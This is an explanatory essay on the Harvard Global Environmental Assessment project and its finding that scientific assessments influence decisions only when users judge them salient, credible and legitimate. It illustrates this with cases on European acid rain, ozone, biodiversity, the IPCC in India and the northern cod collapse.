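# Salience, credibility and legitimacy: when scientific assessments influence decisions

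## What did the Harvard project study, and what did it find?

A scientific assessment is an organised effort to gather and judge existing scientific knowledge for decision-makers. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors review published climate research for the world's governments. Environmental assessments multiplied from the 1980s. Some changed how societies dealt with a problem, but many others had little effect. Governments now commission similar reviews of the risks of advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems).

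The Global Environmental Assessment project, which William Clark led at Harvard University from 1995, studied why some assessments matter and others don't. Its researchers concluded that an assessment influences its intended users only when they see it as relevant to their own choices (salience), technically sound (credibility) and fairly produced (legitimacy). Scientists who advise governments had mostly worried about credibility, as did the project's researchers at first. The project's main finding was that good science can fail to influence users if it lacks either salience or legitimacy.

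### What counts as an assessment

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form meant to help decision making. "Formal" means that an outsider can easily tell who took part, who issued the result and what the effort produced. Assessors may summarise existing studies or do new research, and may cover a subject broadly or narrowly. Because the result must be public, the definition excludes confidential advice to a minister. The team chose this limit because earlier research had led them to suspect that the influence of private advice depends on very different factors. "Decision makers" includes companies, laboratories, campaign groups and citizens as well as officials.

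Researchers write papers to report a result to other specialists, usually on a question that the specialists themselves found worth asking. Assessors start from a decision that somebody else faces and work out what the accumulated research implies for it. Unlike a regulation, an assessment binds nobody, even when a government has paid for it.

Lobbying documents are harder to distinguish from assessments, because a trade association can also assemble selected knowledge, publish it and aim it at decision makers. A lobbyist starts with a conclusion and looks for evidence to support it, whereas assessors should draw their conclusions from the evidence. Readers can rarely tell from the finished document which of these happened, so a suspicious reader may well treat an assessment as lobbying. Much of what the project later wrote about legitimacy concerns that suspicion.

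The project used the word "global" in its name broadly. An assessment qualified if the problem had causes or consequences in more than one country, or if the participants came from more than one. Between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, assessors completed two or three such assessments a year on climate change, ozone depletion and acid rain. By 2003, according to Clark and colleagues, large ones were under way on at least a dozen issues.

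### The project and its starting puzzle

The project grew out of the work of the Social Learning Group, to which Clark and Jill Jäger both contributed. The group had traced how societies responded over several decades to acid rain, the thinning of the ozone layer and climate change, and it published the results in two volumes in 2001. It found that ideas and evidence often affected policy slowly and indirectly, and the Harvard team adopted that lesson.

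The US National Science Foundation funded the project. Its *FY 1995 Awards for Research Teams and Research Centers* describes a team based at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, with other researchers at Duke, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. Each year the team recruited doctoral and postdoctoral fellows from the natural and social sciences and focused on one environmental issue or one way of studying assessments. Everyone then met for a week-long summer institute to turn the year's work into a monograph. Besides Clark and Jäger, the leading members included Ronald Mitchell, David Cash and Nancy Dickson.

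Existing theories gave the team conflicting expectations. In one view, policy makers weigh the costs and benefits of every option, welcome new information and put clear questions to scientists, who answer them in an assessment. Other scholars described officials who are short of time and knowledge, settle for a choice that is good enough, and treat science as one of many influences in a long, messy political process. Many scholars of international relations were more pessimistic, expecting each government to discount information from the others because it assumed they had released it to gain an advantage. These theories could explain why an assessment did or did not have influence, but they did not predict specifically when it would. The researchers therefore started from individual cases and developed their explanation from those.

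In one of those cases, assessments of climate change had appeared since the 1970s without much effect on international politics. Then an assessment produced at Villach, Austria, in 1985 transformed the debate. Wendy Torrance, who studied the case for the project, looked for the explanation in both the content of the assessments and the political circumstances.

The team first looked for governments and other bodies that adopted different policies, or behaved differently, because of an assessment. That test was too strict, since even a successful assessment rarely settles a policy directly. The researchers then widened the search to the whole issue domain, a term they took from the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith. It means the arena in which people and organisations who disagree about facts and policies try to deal with a shared problem. There the team looked for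 changes in beliefs, resources and rules as well as in policy. An assessment could have influence by changing who takes part or how they frame the problem, years before any law changed. The wider definition is more realistic, but it makes it harder to show that the assessment caused the changes, and Clark and colleagues asked their case authors to separate its effects from everything else that was changing at the time.

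The first round of cases led the team to revise two early assumptions. In almost every case, the report itself mattered less than the long process around it, in which scientists, officials and other interested parties gathered data, argued and learned from one another. The researchers had expected the content of the reports, and the ties between their writers and users, to explain most of the variation. The team also saw signs in the cases that salience and legitimacy mattered as well as credibility, which it had assumed would be the quality to study. It noticed afterwards that other scholars had already pointed out the importance of each separately.

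The case authors then re-examined their material more systematically for the three qualities, and the team added new cases on local decisions. The cases that suggested the pattern also served to illustrate it, so they are limited evidence for it. Clark and colleagues say they meant to explore propositions and leave hypothesis testing to others. They chose a variety of cases, including negotiations over genetically modified organisms, acid rain policy in Central and Eastern Europe, coastal planning in Maine and Hawaii, and farmers' use of rainfall forecasts in Zimbabwe. Several of the local studies did not meet the project's own definition of a global assessment. Nine case studies can show that a lack of legitimacy sometimes makes an assessment fail, but not how often this happens.

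The project published its results over about four years. In a 2002 working paper, *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues set out the three qualities and argued that an institution's rules on participation, framing and scope help an assessment to achieve them. Three books followed. Sheila Jasanoff and Marybeth Long Martello edited *Earthly Politics* (2004), on the local and the global in environmental governance, and Alexander Farrell and Jäger edited a volume on the design of assessments (2005). *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), an MIT Press collection edited by Mitchell, Clark and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the influence of assessments.

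### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A house buyer commissions or receives a surveyor's report on the home's condition. This is a small assessment, and it can fail in each of the ways the project described.

Salience is a user's judgement that an assessment addresses questions relevant to the user's own choices, in time to matter. A house survey that dates the brickwork but omits the damp is not salient to the buyer, and neither is a survey of the damp that arrives a week after the sale. The standard definitions of salience, credibility and legitimacy come from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. They give the example of a farmer who needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much rain to expect. They also describe a classic trap in which scientists pick questions that other scientists find interesting and tractable but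 that have no bearing on anything a decision maker can do. Information at the wrong scale also lacks salience.

Credibility is a user's judgement that an assessment's facts and arguments are scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most users cannot check these things themselves. Cash and colleagues observe that they instead consider who took part, which organisations backed the work, whether those organisations have been right before, and whether the procedure looked like science or like bargaining between interests. Credibility is hardest to establish where experts disagree, because anyone who dislikes the conclusions can point to the disagreement. It can also change as users find out whether earlier predictions came true.

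Legitimacy is a user's judgement that an assessment was produced fairly, without bias, and with the user's concerns considered. Suppose the seller chose the surveyor and decided which questions the survey would cover. Even if everything in the survey were true, the buyer could object that it left out the buyer's concerns. With scientific assessments, users look at who was included and who was not, who made that choice, and how the participants checked and released the results. Clark and colleagues argue that science no longer commands the reverence people once gave to religion and royalty, so its authority in public affairs has to rest on rules that the affected parties have freely agreed to.

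The seller's surveyor also raises a doubt about the facts. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that the three qualities can overlap, and the overlap between credibility and legitimacy is especially large because users judge both partly by the process. When critics call an assessment biased, they may mean that its claims are wrong or that its procedure was unfair. Often they mean both, and they may not distinguish the two.

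### One scientist, two scientists, several decision makers

Cash and colleagues offer a deliberately crude illustration, which they call a set of caricatures, to show where each quality comes from.

It begins with one scientist who supplies knowledge to one decision maker. The problem at this stage is salience, because the two work in different institutions with different habits, and what the scientist considers important may be of no use to the decision maker. Unless they talk, the scientist can't know which questions to answer.

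Now a second scientist arrives, perhaps from another discipline or another part of the world, with different information and a conflicting recommendation. Both scientists address the right question, so the choice between them depends on credibility. The decision maker will probably listen to the one who seems more plausible or accurate.

In the last version, several decision makers differ over how to frame the problem, whose concerns belong on the agenda and which options deserve study. A process that suits one of them can look rigged to another and so lack legitimacy in that person's eyes. That person may then refuse to use the results, however relevant and accurate they are. Real cases involve many scientists, many decision makers and several issues at once, and much of the project's practical advice concerns boundary work, the drawing and bridging of lines between such groups.

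The illustration is good for teaching but a little misleading as theory, because each problem can exist before more people are added. A lone decision maker can distrust a lone scientist, and the house buyer example shows that a single user can have a complaint about fairness. Adding people makes each problem harder to avoid.

### Why the same report can pass and fail

The project calls salience, credibility and legitimacy attributions because they are judgements that users make about an assessment, each by their own standards. This means nobody can determine them from the report alone, and anyone asking whether an assessment is credible has to specify to whom.

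Cash and colleagues use the High Plains Aquifer, the underground reserve that supplies farms across the US Great Plains, to illustrate how two audiences might judge the same documents differently on salience, credibility and legitimacy. A state water plan is salient to officials who allocate water across the whole state, but not to a farmer who finds nothing in it about local concerns. The officials trust the state geological survey, which employs the state's best geologists and submits its work to peer review, while landowners reply that those geologists don't understand conditions on their land. Regulations seem legitimate to the state, which owns the water, but not to people who had no say in rules that affect their livelihoods.

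Assessments of global environmental change also matter less to decision makers in developing countries than to those in industrialised ones, according to a US National Academies review of how to run future American assessments. The review took this finding from Frank Biermann, who had studied India for the Harvard project, so it repeats the project's evidence rather than testing it independently.

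People make these judgements personally, but Cash and colleagues point out that users more readily accept information as salient, credible or legitimate when others already do. An early endorsement or walkout by a few participants could therefore influence whether many others accept an assessment.

Because the framework treats credibility as something people attribute to an assessment, they can doubt a sound assessment that they need or find a poor one highly credible. The framework helps to explain which assessments people use, but deciding whether they are right to use them requires judging the science itself.

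### Two research programmes that often get merged

Many readers encounter the three qualities in a different publication, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and had been cited 2,372 times by April 2025. It came out of related research on how science and technology in general can serve sustainable development, and is not a report of the assessment project. The 2002 paper with the caricatures belongs to the same related research and lists the assessment project among its predecessors. *Researching and Assessing Sustainability*, a notice from the Belfer Center, the Harvard centre that housed the work, describes this research as a new project under Clark and Dickson with its own core grant from the National Science Foundation.

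The confusion is understandable because the people and the vocabulary are largely the same. Later authors commonly trace the three qualities to the 2002 and 2003 papers alone, as *From regional climate models to usable information* does. *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (2020), by Cash himself and Belloy, presents them as part of a general model of how knowledge leads to action.

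But the two programmes studied different things. The sustainability research in the 2002 paper compared water management on the Great Plains, forecasts of El Niño (the periodic Pacific warming that disrupts rainfall) in the Pacific islands and southern Africa, the breeding of maize and wheat with farmers' help, and fish stock estimates in the North Atlantic. In the more successful cases, scientists dealt repeatedly with identifiable users. A forecaster who gets the question wrong one season can ask the water manager what to change before the next season. Scientists who write a large international assessment may wait years for a second attempt, and they will never meet most of their readers.

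The 2003 paper concludes that efforts are more likely to succeed when they raise all three qualities together. The assessment project went further and suggested that a minimum of each is necessary for influence, though not sufficient. The evidence for this stronger claim about large assessments is in the 2006 volume. The sustainability research lends it some support by analogy, but less than fully separate research would, because both cover the aquifer and the southern African forecasts.

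## How can an assessment change decisions without dictating them?

The Harvard researchers looked for influence across a whole issue domain because treaties and laws, though easy to count, come late and have many causes. Clark and colleagues compare the domain at two dates, often a decade or more apart. They ask who takes part, what those people want and believe, which institutions constrain them, how they frame the problem, and what governments and polluters do. An assessment can change any of these, but so can new technology or an unrelated shift in public attention.

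### Two ways to misread the record

Changes that follow an assessment may have other causes. Many Central and East European countries reported that their emissions fell by 20–25% between 1990 and the end of 1991. Anyone who had published an assessment of acid rain in 1989 could have claimed this as a success, but Moldan and Hak (2007) attribute the fall mainly to lower economic output as the communist economies collapsed.

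An assessment can influence decisions even if policy doesn't change quickly. Susanne Moser, who studied coastal planning for the project, found that projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on policy in Maine and Hawaii but contributed to long-term changes in both states' issue domains. Acid rain policy also moved slowly. Swedish scientists assessed the damage from sulphur for a United Nations conference in 1972 and estimated that half of Sweden's lakes and rivers would become critically acidic within 50 years if emissions kept rising. European governments signed a convention on the problem in 1979 and agreed the first cuts in 1985 (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019, *Acid rain and air pollution*).

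### Participants, discussion and framing

An assessment can affect decisions by changing who takes part, what they discuss or how they frame the problem. European acid rain policy provides examples of all three.

New participants often join because an assessment creates work for them. In 1988 the air pollution convention's governing body asked every member government to map how much acid its soils and waters could tolerate. Ministries needed scientists to draw the maps. Grennfelt and colleagues say this kind of national data collection built expertise in each country and put its scientists in direct contact with its policy makers. Those scientists could then take part in later arguments.

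An assessment can change the goals, options and knowledge that people discuss. In the 1970s, researchers from 11 countries measured how much sulphur crossed borders and set out the results in tables that became known as blame matrices. A government could look up how much of its acid rain came from each neighbour. This new knowledge made new goals and options worth discussing, because a country that receives most of its sulphur from abroad can't solve the problem by cutting only its own emissions.

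How an issue is framed shapes what kind of problem people think it is. When Sweden first raised acid rain at the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), other delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, was losing the argument until he reminded them that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents. The comparison persuaded them that air pollution might be an international matter, even though it told them nothing new about sulphur, and they agreed to look into it.

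### A balance that information can upset

The project's model of change begins with a stable balance among goals, options and knowledge, as in the case of the tall chimneys. Officials wanted clean air in cities (the goal), believed that sulphur dioxide did its harm near the source (the knowledge) and could build higher chimneys (the option). Each part supported the others, so nobody had a reason to reopen the question.

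Evidence that sulphur travels hundreds of kilometres upset this arrangement, because it showed that taller chimneys moved the damage to someone else's lakes. Officials had to look for ways to remove the sulphur, and once they were paying for that, they had to decide which lakes and forests to protect. The same process could have started with a new option, such as a cheaper filter, or a new goal, such as a new political demand.

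Much information has no effect on decisions. Clark and colleagues observe that decision makers tend to ignore it when they are firmly committed to their goals and options, when the issue seems too minor to deserve attention, or when they believe that other governments respond only to power. They are more receptive when they are already unsure what to do. The model is more useful for explaining a change afterwards than for predicting which report will cause one.

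### The RAINS model and the 1994 sulphur protocol

The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution had members on both sides of the iron curtain. Its 1985 protocol required countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. They reached this agreement without an integrated computer model, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*. A flat percentage is simple and looks fair, but it can waste a lot of money.

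Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur. Half of A's sulphur falls on sensitive lakes, but only a tenth of B's does, and removing a unit costs €1 in A and €3 in B. If both countries halve their emissions, the lakes receive 30 fewer units at a cost of €200. If A alone cuts 60 units, the lakes receive the same reduction for €60. However, A then pays the full cost and will want a justification for this.

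To work this out for a continent, negotiators needed a measure of sensitivity. They adopted the critical load, the amount of pollution an ecosystem can bear without significant harm. Limestone soils neutralise acid, so they have higher critical loads than granite soils. *The use of critical loads in emission reduction agreements in Europe* reports that the areas with low critical loads lie mostly in northern and central Europe. The Umweltbundesamt (2016), Germany's environment agency, dates the agreed scientific definitions to a Nordic programme in 1986. Many scientists were sceptical at first, but in 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base its next negotiations on critical loads.

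The calculations came from RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation), a model that the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria began to develop in 1983. RAINS estimates each country's sulphur emissions from its energy use, along with the cost of the available ways to reduce them. It then estimates where the wind will carry the sulphur and compares the amount that lands in each area with the critical load there. Users can enter a set of emissions to see the damage, or an environmental target to find the cheapest combination of national cuts.

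Before they used RAINS, negotiators had been planning a uniform cut of 60%, according to Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*. In 1992 they asked IIASA to compare several scenarios. In one of them, the share of ecosystems that received more sulphur than their critical load fell from 30% in 1990 to 7%. With minor alterations, this scenario became the basis of the protocol that governments signed in Oslo in June 1994. Hordijk and Amann put the saving over the uniform plan at several billion euros a year. Both men led work on the model, so they had an interest in its success, but the protocol itself confirms that governments abandoned equal cuts. The United Nations (1994) text gives these figures, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year:

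| Country | Emissions in 1980 | Emissions in 1990 | Ceiling for 2000 | Cut from 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7,494 | 5,803 | 1,300 | 83% |
| Sweden | 507 | 130 | 100 | 80% |
| United Kingdom | 4,898 | 3,780 | 2,449 | 50% |
| Czech Republic | 2,257 | 1,876 | 1,128 | 50% |
| Poland | 4,100 | 3,210 | 2,583 | 37% |
| Greece | 400 | 510 | 595 | none |

Greece could emit more than it had in 1980, which a treaty of equal cuts would have ruled out. The percentages are a poor measure of effort, though, because Sweden had made most of its cut by 1990, while Germany still had to remove 4.5 million tonnes a year.

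Governments bargained over these ceilings, so RAINS did not dictate them. The United Kingdom got until 2010 to make the 80% cut that Sweden accepted for 2000. The signatories also foresaw that some ceilings would be looser than the model's cheapest allocation for closing 60% of the gap between 1990 deposition and critical loads. Countries with looser ceilings had only to "make every effort" to revise their obligations later. The model changed which agreements governments could seriously consider, because they could now see what an unequal deal would cost and protect. The signatories also wrote the method into the treaty. *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2008), published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, commits them to arrange regular updates of the optimised allocations.

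IIASA had funding from scientific organisations in both East and West, and governments could check the data on their own countries, so no single government could easily be accused of rigging the results. Yet critical loads involve political choices as well as chemistry. The protocol's map uses a value for each grid square that leaves the most sensitive 5% of ecosystems unprotected, and no measurement can establish that 5% is acceptable. Patt, in *Analytic Frameworks and Politics*, argues that policy makers temporarily saw critical loads as less value-laden and more reliable than other kinds of analysis. He adds that they overlooked the politics and uncertainties because they wanted rapid action. Critical loads may have been influential partly because they seemed neutral.

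### Why Central and East European governments began to pay attention

Several communist governments signed the 1985 protocol and then did little to carry it out. After 1989 their successors had more urgent economic and political concerns than acid rain. *European Politics with a Scientific Face* (VanDeveer, 1998) found that countries on the edge of Europe contributed less research on pollution damage than the leading states did. They also differed in how far they used the assessments in foreign policy and in whether they had institutions to connect the assessments to policy at home.

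Their interest grew when they sought to join the European Union (EU), because members must adopt its environmental rules. Officials in these countries read the convention's assessments partly as a forecast. If the leading states agreed on critical loads, European policy would probably follow, and governments hoping to join had reason to prepare. The European Parliament's *The enlargement process of the EU* (2003) reported that the countries due to join, including Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, were generally on track to align their regulations with the EU's, although compliance would be harder.

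VanDeveer attributes the assessments' growing influence in the region mostly to this political change, not to changes in the assessments. Reports on European sulphur became salient in Warsaw and Prague because their readers' circumstances had changed. This limits what assessors can achieve through better design. It also means influence doesn't always require persuasion, since an official could follow the assessments closely to see where Germany was heading without having any opinion on soil chemistry.

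### Ozone: too few options and the wrong question

RAINS gave negotiators more options to consider, whereas assessors in the project's ozone case narrowed the options. CFCs, which destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, were common in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and cleaning solvents. Assessors of the alternatives concentrated on substitute chemicals. Their work helped governments and manufacturers judge whether they could do without CFCs, but it drew attention away from solutions that needed no new chemical, such as pump sprays, cleaning with water, or better maintenance of cooling equipment. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down.

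Developing countries had a different objection, which was that they shouldn't have to pay for a problem others had caused. They had released only a small share of the CFCs, and many of their citizens were just beginning to buy refrigerators. A list of substitutes didn't address this objection, and a few companies in rich countries would make and sell the products on it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out.

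Their resistance eased after negotiators reframed the problem as mainly rich countries' responsibility. On that view, rich countries owed poorer ones the cost of switching. Governments meeting in London in 1990 agreed to create a fund to cover that cost. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

The new framing probably helped, since a government can accept compensation more easily than charity. But it came with the money, so we can't separate their effects, and China and India may just have been holding out for a better price.

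### What the wide definition costs

A count of laws would include the 1994 sulphur protocol but omit the national experts who drew the maps, the shift from equal cuts to ecosystem protection and the attention of future EU members. An assessment can also influence people outside the group it serves. Noelle Eckley Selin, another of the project's case authors, studied the convention's assessments of persistent organic pollutants, which are long-lasting toxic chemicals such as DDT. These assessments concentrated on Europe and North America but significantly influenced global negotiations. Clark and colleagues conclude that assessments differ in the type of influence they have as well as the amount.

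Looking so widely makes claims of influence harder to disprove. Over ten years or more, some participant, goal, belief or rule will almost certainly change, and a researcher who wants to find influence can point to that change. If nothing relevant has changed, the researcher can say it's too early to tell. To make the claim testable, someone has to specify in advance who should change, how and by when, and then estimate what would have happened without the assessment.

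RAINS is a stronger case than most because negotiators had a plan for equal cuts, asked for calculations and then signed a different agreement. This is good evidence that the model influenced the treaty's design. The evidence that it reduced pollution is much weaker. Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% or more since their peak, but Germany and some other western countries had begun to act before the model guided any agreement, and much of the East's early reduction came from factory closures.

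## What happens when an assessment fails one of the three tests?

European governments could check the data RAINS held on their own countries. Few users of an assessment can do this, so most rely on signs that a layperson can judge.

### Judging by proxy

Cash and colleagues call this judging credibility "by proxy". Proxies such as the authors' names, their past record and the source of funding also affect legitimacy, and the same proxy can have opposite effects on different readers. A list of authors from five rich countries may reassure a reader in Washington about the science and convince a reader in Delhi that the process was unfair. Users need proxies less for salience, because they can usually see whether a report covers their problem, but a busy official may check only who requested it.

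Cash and Clark (2001), in *From Science to Policy*, expect identical findings to affect policy differently depending on whether they come from IIASA, the IPCC, the US Department of Energy or Greenpeace. They also point out that many users never see the report. Farmers hear about climate change from agricultural advisers, local universities, seed companies and local media, which they have learned to trust on other subjects. A farmer's opinion of climate science may therefore depend on whether an adviser was right about fertiliser. These sources rely on others in turn, and the chain may end at the IPCC.

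Cash and Clark found that assessments lose credibility when the policy summary appears to differ from the body of the report. Any patient reader can notice such a difference, even without expertise.

### Salience: the Global Biodiversity Assessment

In November 1995 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a 1,140-page report, in Jakarta. Delegates to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, were meeting there. UNEP (1995) called the report the most comprehensive analysis of biodiversity science ever attempted. Cash and Clark counted more than 1,500 scientists who took part, though other counts are lower. The authors came from over 80 countries. Scientists reviewed the drafts thoroughly, and the published reviews were mostly favourable.

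The delegates largely ignored it, and one scientist who worked on it said it "sank like a lead balloon". Cash and Clark report that it did not shape the political agenda, that governments did not use it as a source-book at home, and that some developing countries were hostile to it.

The report's contents explain much of this. Hrabanski and Pesche (2015), in *From the GBA to the IPBES*, found that ten of its thirteen chapters dealt with evolutionary biology and population ecology, including how to define, monitor and count the variety of life. Two chapters covered human influence and economic value, and one covered conservation measures. Ten chapters of biology, however good, were of little use to the treaty's members, who had to settle matters such as who should profit when a company develops a drug from a rainforest plant.

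The organisers had deliberately kept their distance from the treaty to protect the science from politics. They consulted government representatives only occasionally, when the drafts were already being proofread. They also left out policy recommendations, which gave the delegates less to work with. According to Edberg (2014), in *Terminal Evaluation Review form*, a review for the international fund that paid for the assessment, they did this because recommendations might have pre-empted the treaty members' own deliberations.

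Edberg nevertheless rated the project's effectiveness as satisfactory, because UNEP had finished the report and distributed it. The treaty's scientific advisory body had accepted a draft. A 1996 evaluation said that countries were already using the assessment, but Edberg notes that it did not say which countries or how. Within a few months of publication, UNEP sent out 2,300 copies of the full report, fewer than two for each scientist who took part. Edberg's rating is compatible with Cash and Clark's verdict, since a fund can get the document it paid for even if the intended readers never use it.

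Lack of salience can't be the whole explanation, however. Some of the treaty's members had refused to condone a scientific assessment from outside. One critic objected to the process, complaining that "the scientific community just decided we needed this and did it". Cash and Clark contrast this with the ozone assessment of 1985, which appeared when the main participants in the coming negotiations wanted an authoritative account. A more relevant biodiversity report might still have met resistance, because its readers had never asked for one.

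The organisers of the next assessment, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2001–2005, tried to avoid these faults. They raised about $16 million from many donors, whereas the earlier assessment had received $3.3 million, mainly from one. They also set up a board to involve the people who would use the results. Hrabanski and Pesche found that the new assessment's internal design notes used concepts taken directly from the Harvard project. Robert Watson, who had co-chaired the failed assessment, co-chaired the new board.

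### Legitimacy: the early IPCC in India

Although governments had asked for the IPCC's assessments, Biermann (1999), in *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, found that such assessments had only a limited effect on policy in India. His reasons included the small number of experts from developing countries, India's lack of independent research capacity on global problems, and the low priority of those problems in Indian politics.

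The shortage of experts was large and persistent. Hrabanski and Pesche report that about 80% of participants in the IPCC's first four assessments, published between 1990 and 2007, came from OECD countries, most of which are rich. As a member of the panel, India had a say in approving its summaries. But a government that comments on a finished draft has less control over the questions it covers than the scientists who planned the chapters.

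Indian critics also disputed how others framed the problem. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, attacked a ranking of national emissions by the World Resources Institute, an American think tank. The ranking added methane from poor farmers' rice fields and cattle to carbon dioxide from rich countries' cars. Agarwal and Narain called the farmers' gases "survival emissions" and the drivers' "luxury emissions". They argued that everyone had an equal claim on the atmosphere's capacity to absorb these gases. An equal division would have left India within its share. Although the IPCC had not produced the ranking, it gave Indian readers a reason to scrutinize any Western calculation of who was to blame.

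In *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations* (2000), Biermann also asked whether the assessments were in fact biased. He concluded that many of their components did not seem to favour either side, but that assessors had sometimes disadvantaged developing countries or overlooked their interests through the information they left out, the way they framed the problem or the methods they chose. He argued that even a few such instances could have serious effects, because they fed a general belief that "international science" could not be taken at face value. This is another example of judgement by proxy, since a reader who finds one slanted choice has grounds to suspect the choices that are harder to see.

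Pearce and Mahony's case study for INGSA (2023), a network concerned with scientific advice to governments, describes a fear among developing countries that the West would use its dominance of climate science to dictate climate policy. In 1990 governments created a separate committee to negotiate the climate treaty. This committee also took over the IPCC's work on possible policy responses, according to *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (2025). The IPCC lost this part of its role because of its problems of legitimacy, but it kept its influence as a source of scientific and technical advice.

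Participation has since improved. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record high representation from global south*, 42% of authors in the current cycle work at institutions in the global south, the highest share so far. But author counts are a proxy, and they miss people whose knowledge doesn't come from universities. IIED (2026), a policy research institute, interviewed nine IPCC and biodiversity authors and concluded that meaningful engagement with Indigenous knowledge remains elusive. It recommends that Indigenous people take part from when an assessment's scope is decided.

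India is a better example of missing legitimacy than the Global Biodiversity Assessment is of missing salience, but neither case involves only one problem. Climate change ranked low on the Indian agenda, so even a fair assessment might have had little effect there.

### Credibility: the northern cod

In one case from the related research on sustainability, users rejected an assessment's technical content and turned out to be right. In the 1980s, Canadian government scientists estimated the size of the northern cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, and managers used the estimates to set catch limits. The estimates drew on catch rates from the offshore fleet. Inshore fishermen saw their own catches falling and disputed the claim that the stock was healthy. Cash and colleagues report that the assessors had no comparable way to include the inshore fishermen's observations.

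The offshore figures could mislead. Suppose trawlers catch ten tonnes an hour from a healthy stock. The stock then halves, but the remaining fish gather in dense shoals. The trawlers find these with sonar and still catch ten tonnes an hour. Anyone who infers the size of the stock from that rate will see no decline. Meanwhile, a fisherman whose nets stay in one bay may catch half as much as before.

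The stock collapsed, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

The proxies had been misleading. The scientists had the training, the models and official backing, while the fishermen had an obvious interest in the outcome and what scientists tended to dismiss as anecdotes. The fishermen also judged the science by a proxy, the advisory committee's close ties to the fisheries department. Inshore fishermen considered the department politicised, so they thought the science was too. That suspicion would not have revealed what was wrong with the catch rates, but it made the fishermen less willing to accept the estimates.

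Cash and colleagues classify the fishermen's main complaint as one about legitimacy, because the process counted only the offshore fleet's observations. Leaving out other observations was also a technical fault, since it removed the data that contradicted the estimate. The department later opened its assessments to more of the people affected. Preliminary interviews suggested that this made the assessments both more credible and more legitimate, as one would expect if the two complaints had a common cause.

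The managers, unlike the inshore fishermen, used the assessments. An assessment can therefore greatly influence the people who set the rules even if the people who must follow them reject it.

### Where the scope ends: biosafety and whaling

Assessors also gain or lose users by choosing which questions count as scientific. Aarti Gupta studied this for the Harvard project in the negotiations that led to the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, an agreement on trade in living genetically modified organisms. Governments had to decide what information about these organisms to produce and exchange. Many developing countries wanted it to cover social and economic effects, such as those on small farmers, while the main exporting countries wanted to limit it to biological risk.

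The narrower scope threatened both salience and legitimacy, even though it sounds more scientific. The assessment would have been less salient to a ministry that feared for its farmers' livelihoods, because it would have left out the ministry's main concern. The ministry could also have challenged its legitimacy by objecting that exporters had ruled out the question because they disliked the likely answers. The final text allows importing countries to take some socio-economic effects into account, within their other international obligations. Clark and colleagues conclude more broadly from Gupta's study that governments could not agree on how to share information until they had settled whether there was a problem and of what kind.

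Scientists who advised the International Whaling Commission, the intergovernmental body that regulates whaling, were asked to estimate how many whales members could catch without depleting a stock. They lost legitimacy when they also began advising on what should be caught. Whether people should kill whales depends not only on how many a population can lose each year, but also on what one thinks is owed to whales and to whalers.

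It would be hard to draw a general rule from these two cases about whether a broad scope is good or bad. Developing countries in the biosafety talks wanted more of their own questions answered, whereas members of the whaling commission thought scientists were answering a question that was for the members to decide. An assessor can study the economic effects of a ban without saying whether to impose it, and that distinction would have helped in both cases.

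### The threshold rule

The project claims that users disregard an assessment that falls below a minimum level of salience, credibility or legitimacy, however strong it is on the other two. Above these minimums, strength in one quality can partly make up for weakness in another. Clark and colleagues wrote that reaching all three thresholds appeared to be "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for influence.

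As a rule, an assessment can influence a user only if the user's scores for salience, credibility and legitimacy each reach that user's minimum.

Suppose a government official scores two assessments out of ten for salience, credibility and legitimacy, and requires at least 5 on each. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody in the project scored assessments this way.

| Assessment | Salience | Credibility | Legitimacy | Average | Can it influence the official? |
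|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | No |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Yes |

Assessment A has the higher average but fails because its legitimacy is below 5. If its organisers hire better scientists and raise its credibility to 10, it still fails. If they invite the people they left out and raise its legitimacy from 3 to 5, it passes. It might then have more influence than B, because once it passes, its two 9s can make up for a barely adequate legitimacy score.

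Assessment B passes all three tests, but it may still not influence the decision, because the official may be firmly committed to another policy or have no money. The rule excludes some assessments but doesn't predict which of the rest will succeed.

A landowner might have the same minimums for salience and credibility but need a legitimacy score of 7, perhaps because the government has ignored landowners before. Even if the landowner gives B the same three 6s, B fails with the landowner. Cash and colleagues say that efforts to link knowledge to action work only when they reach sufficient levels with multiple audiences at the same time. This is hard because a change that pleases the landowner may lower the official's scores.

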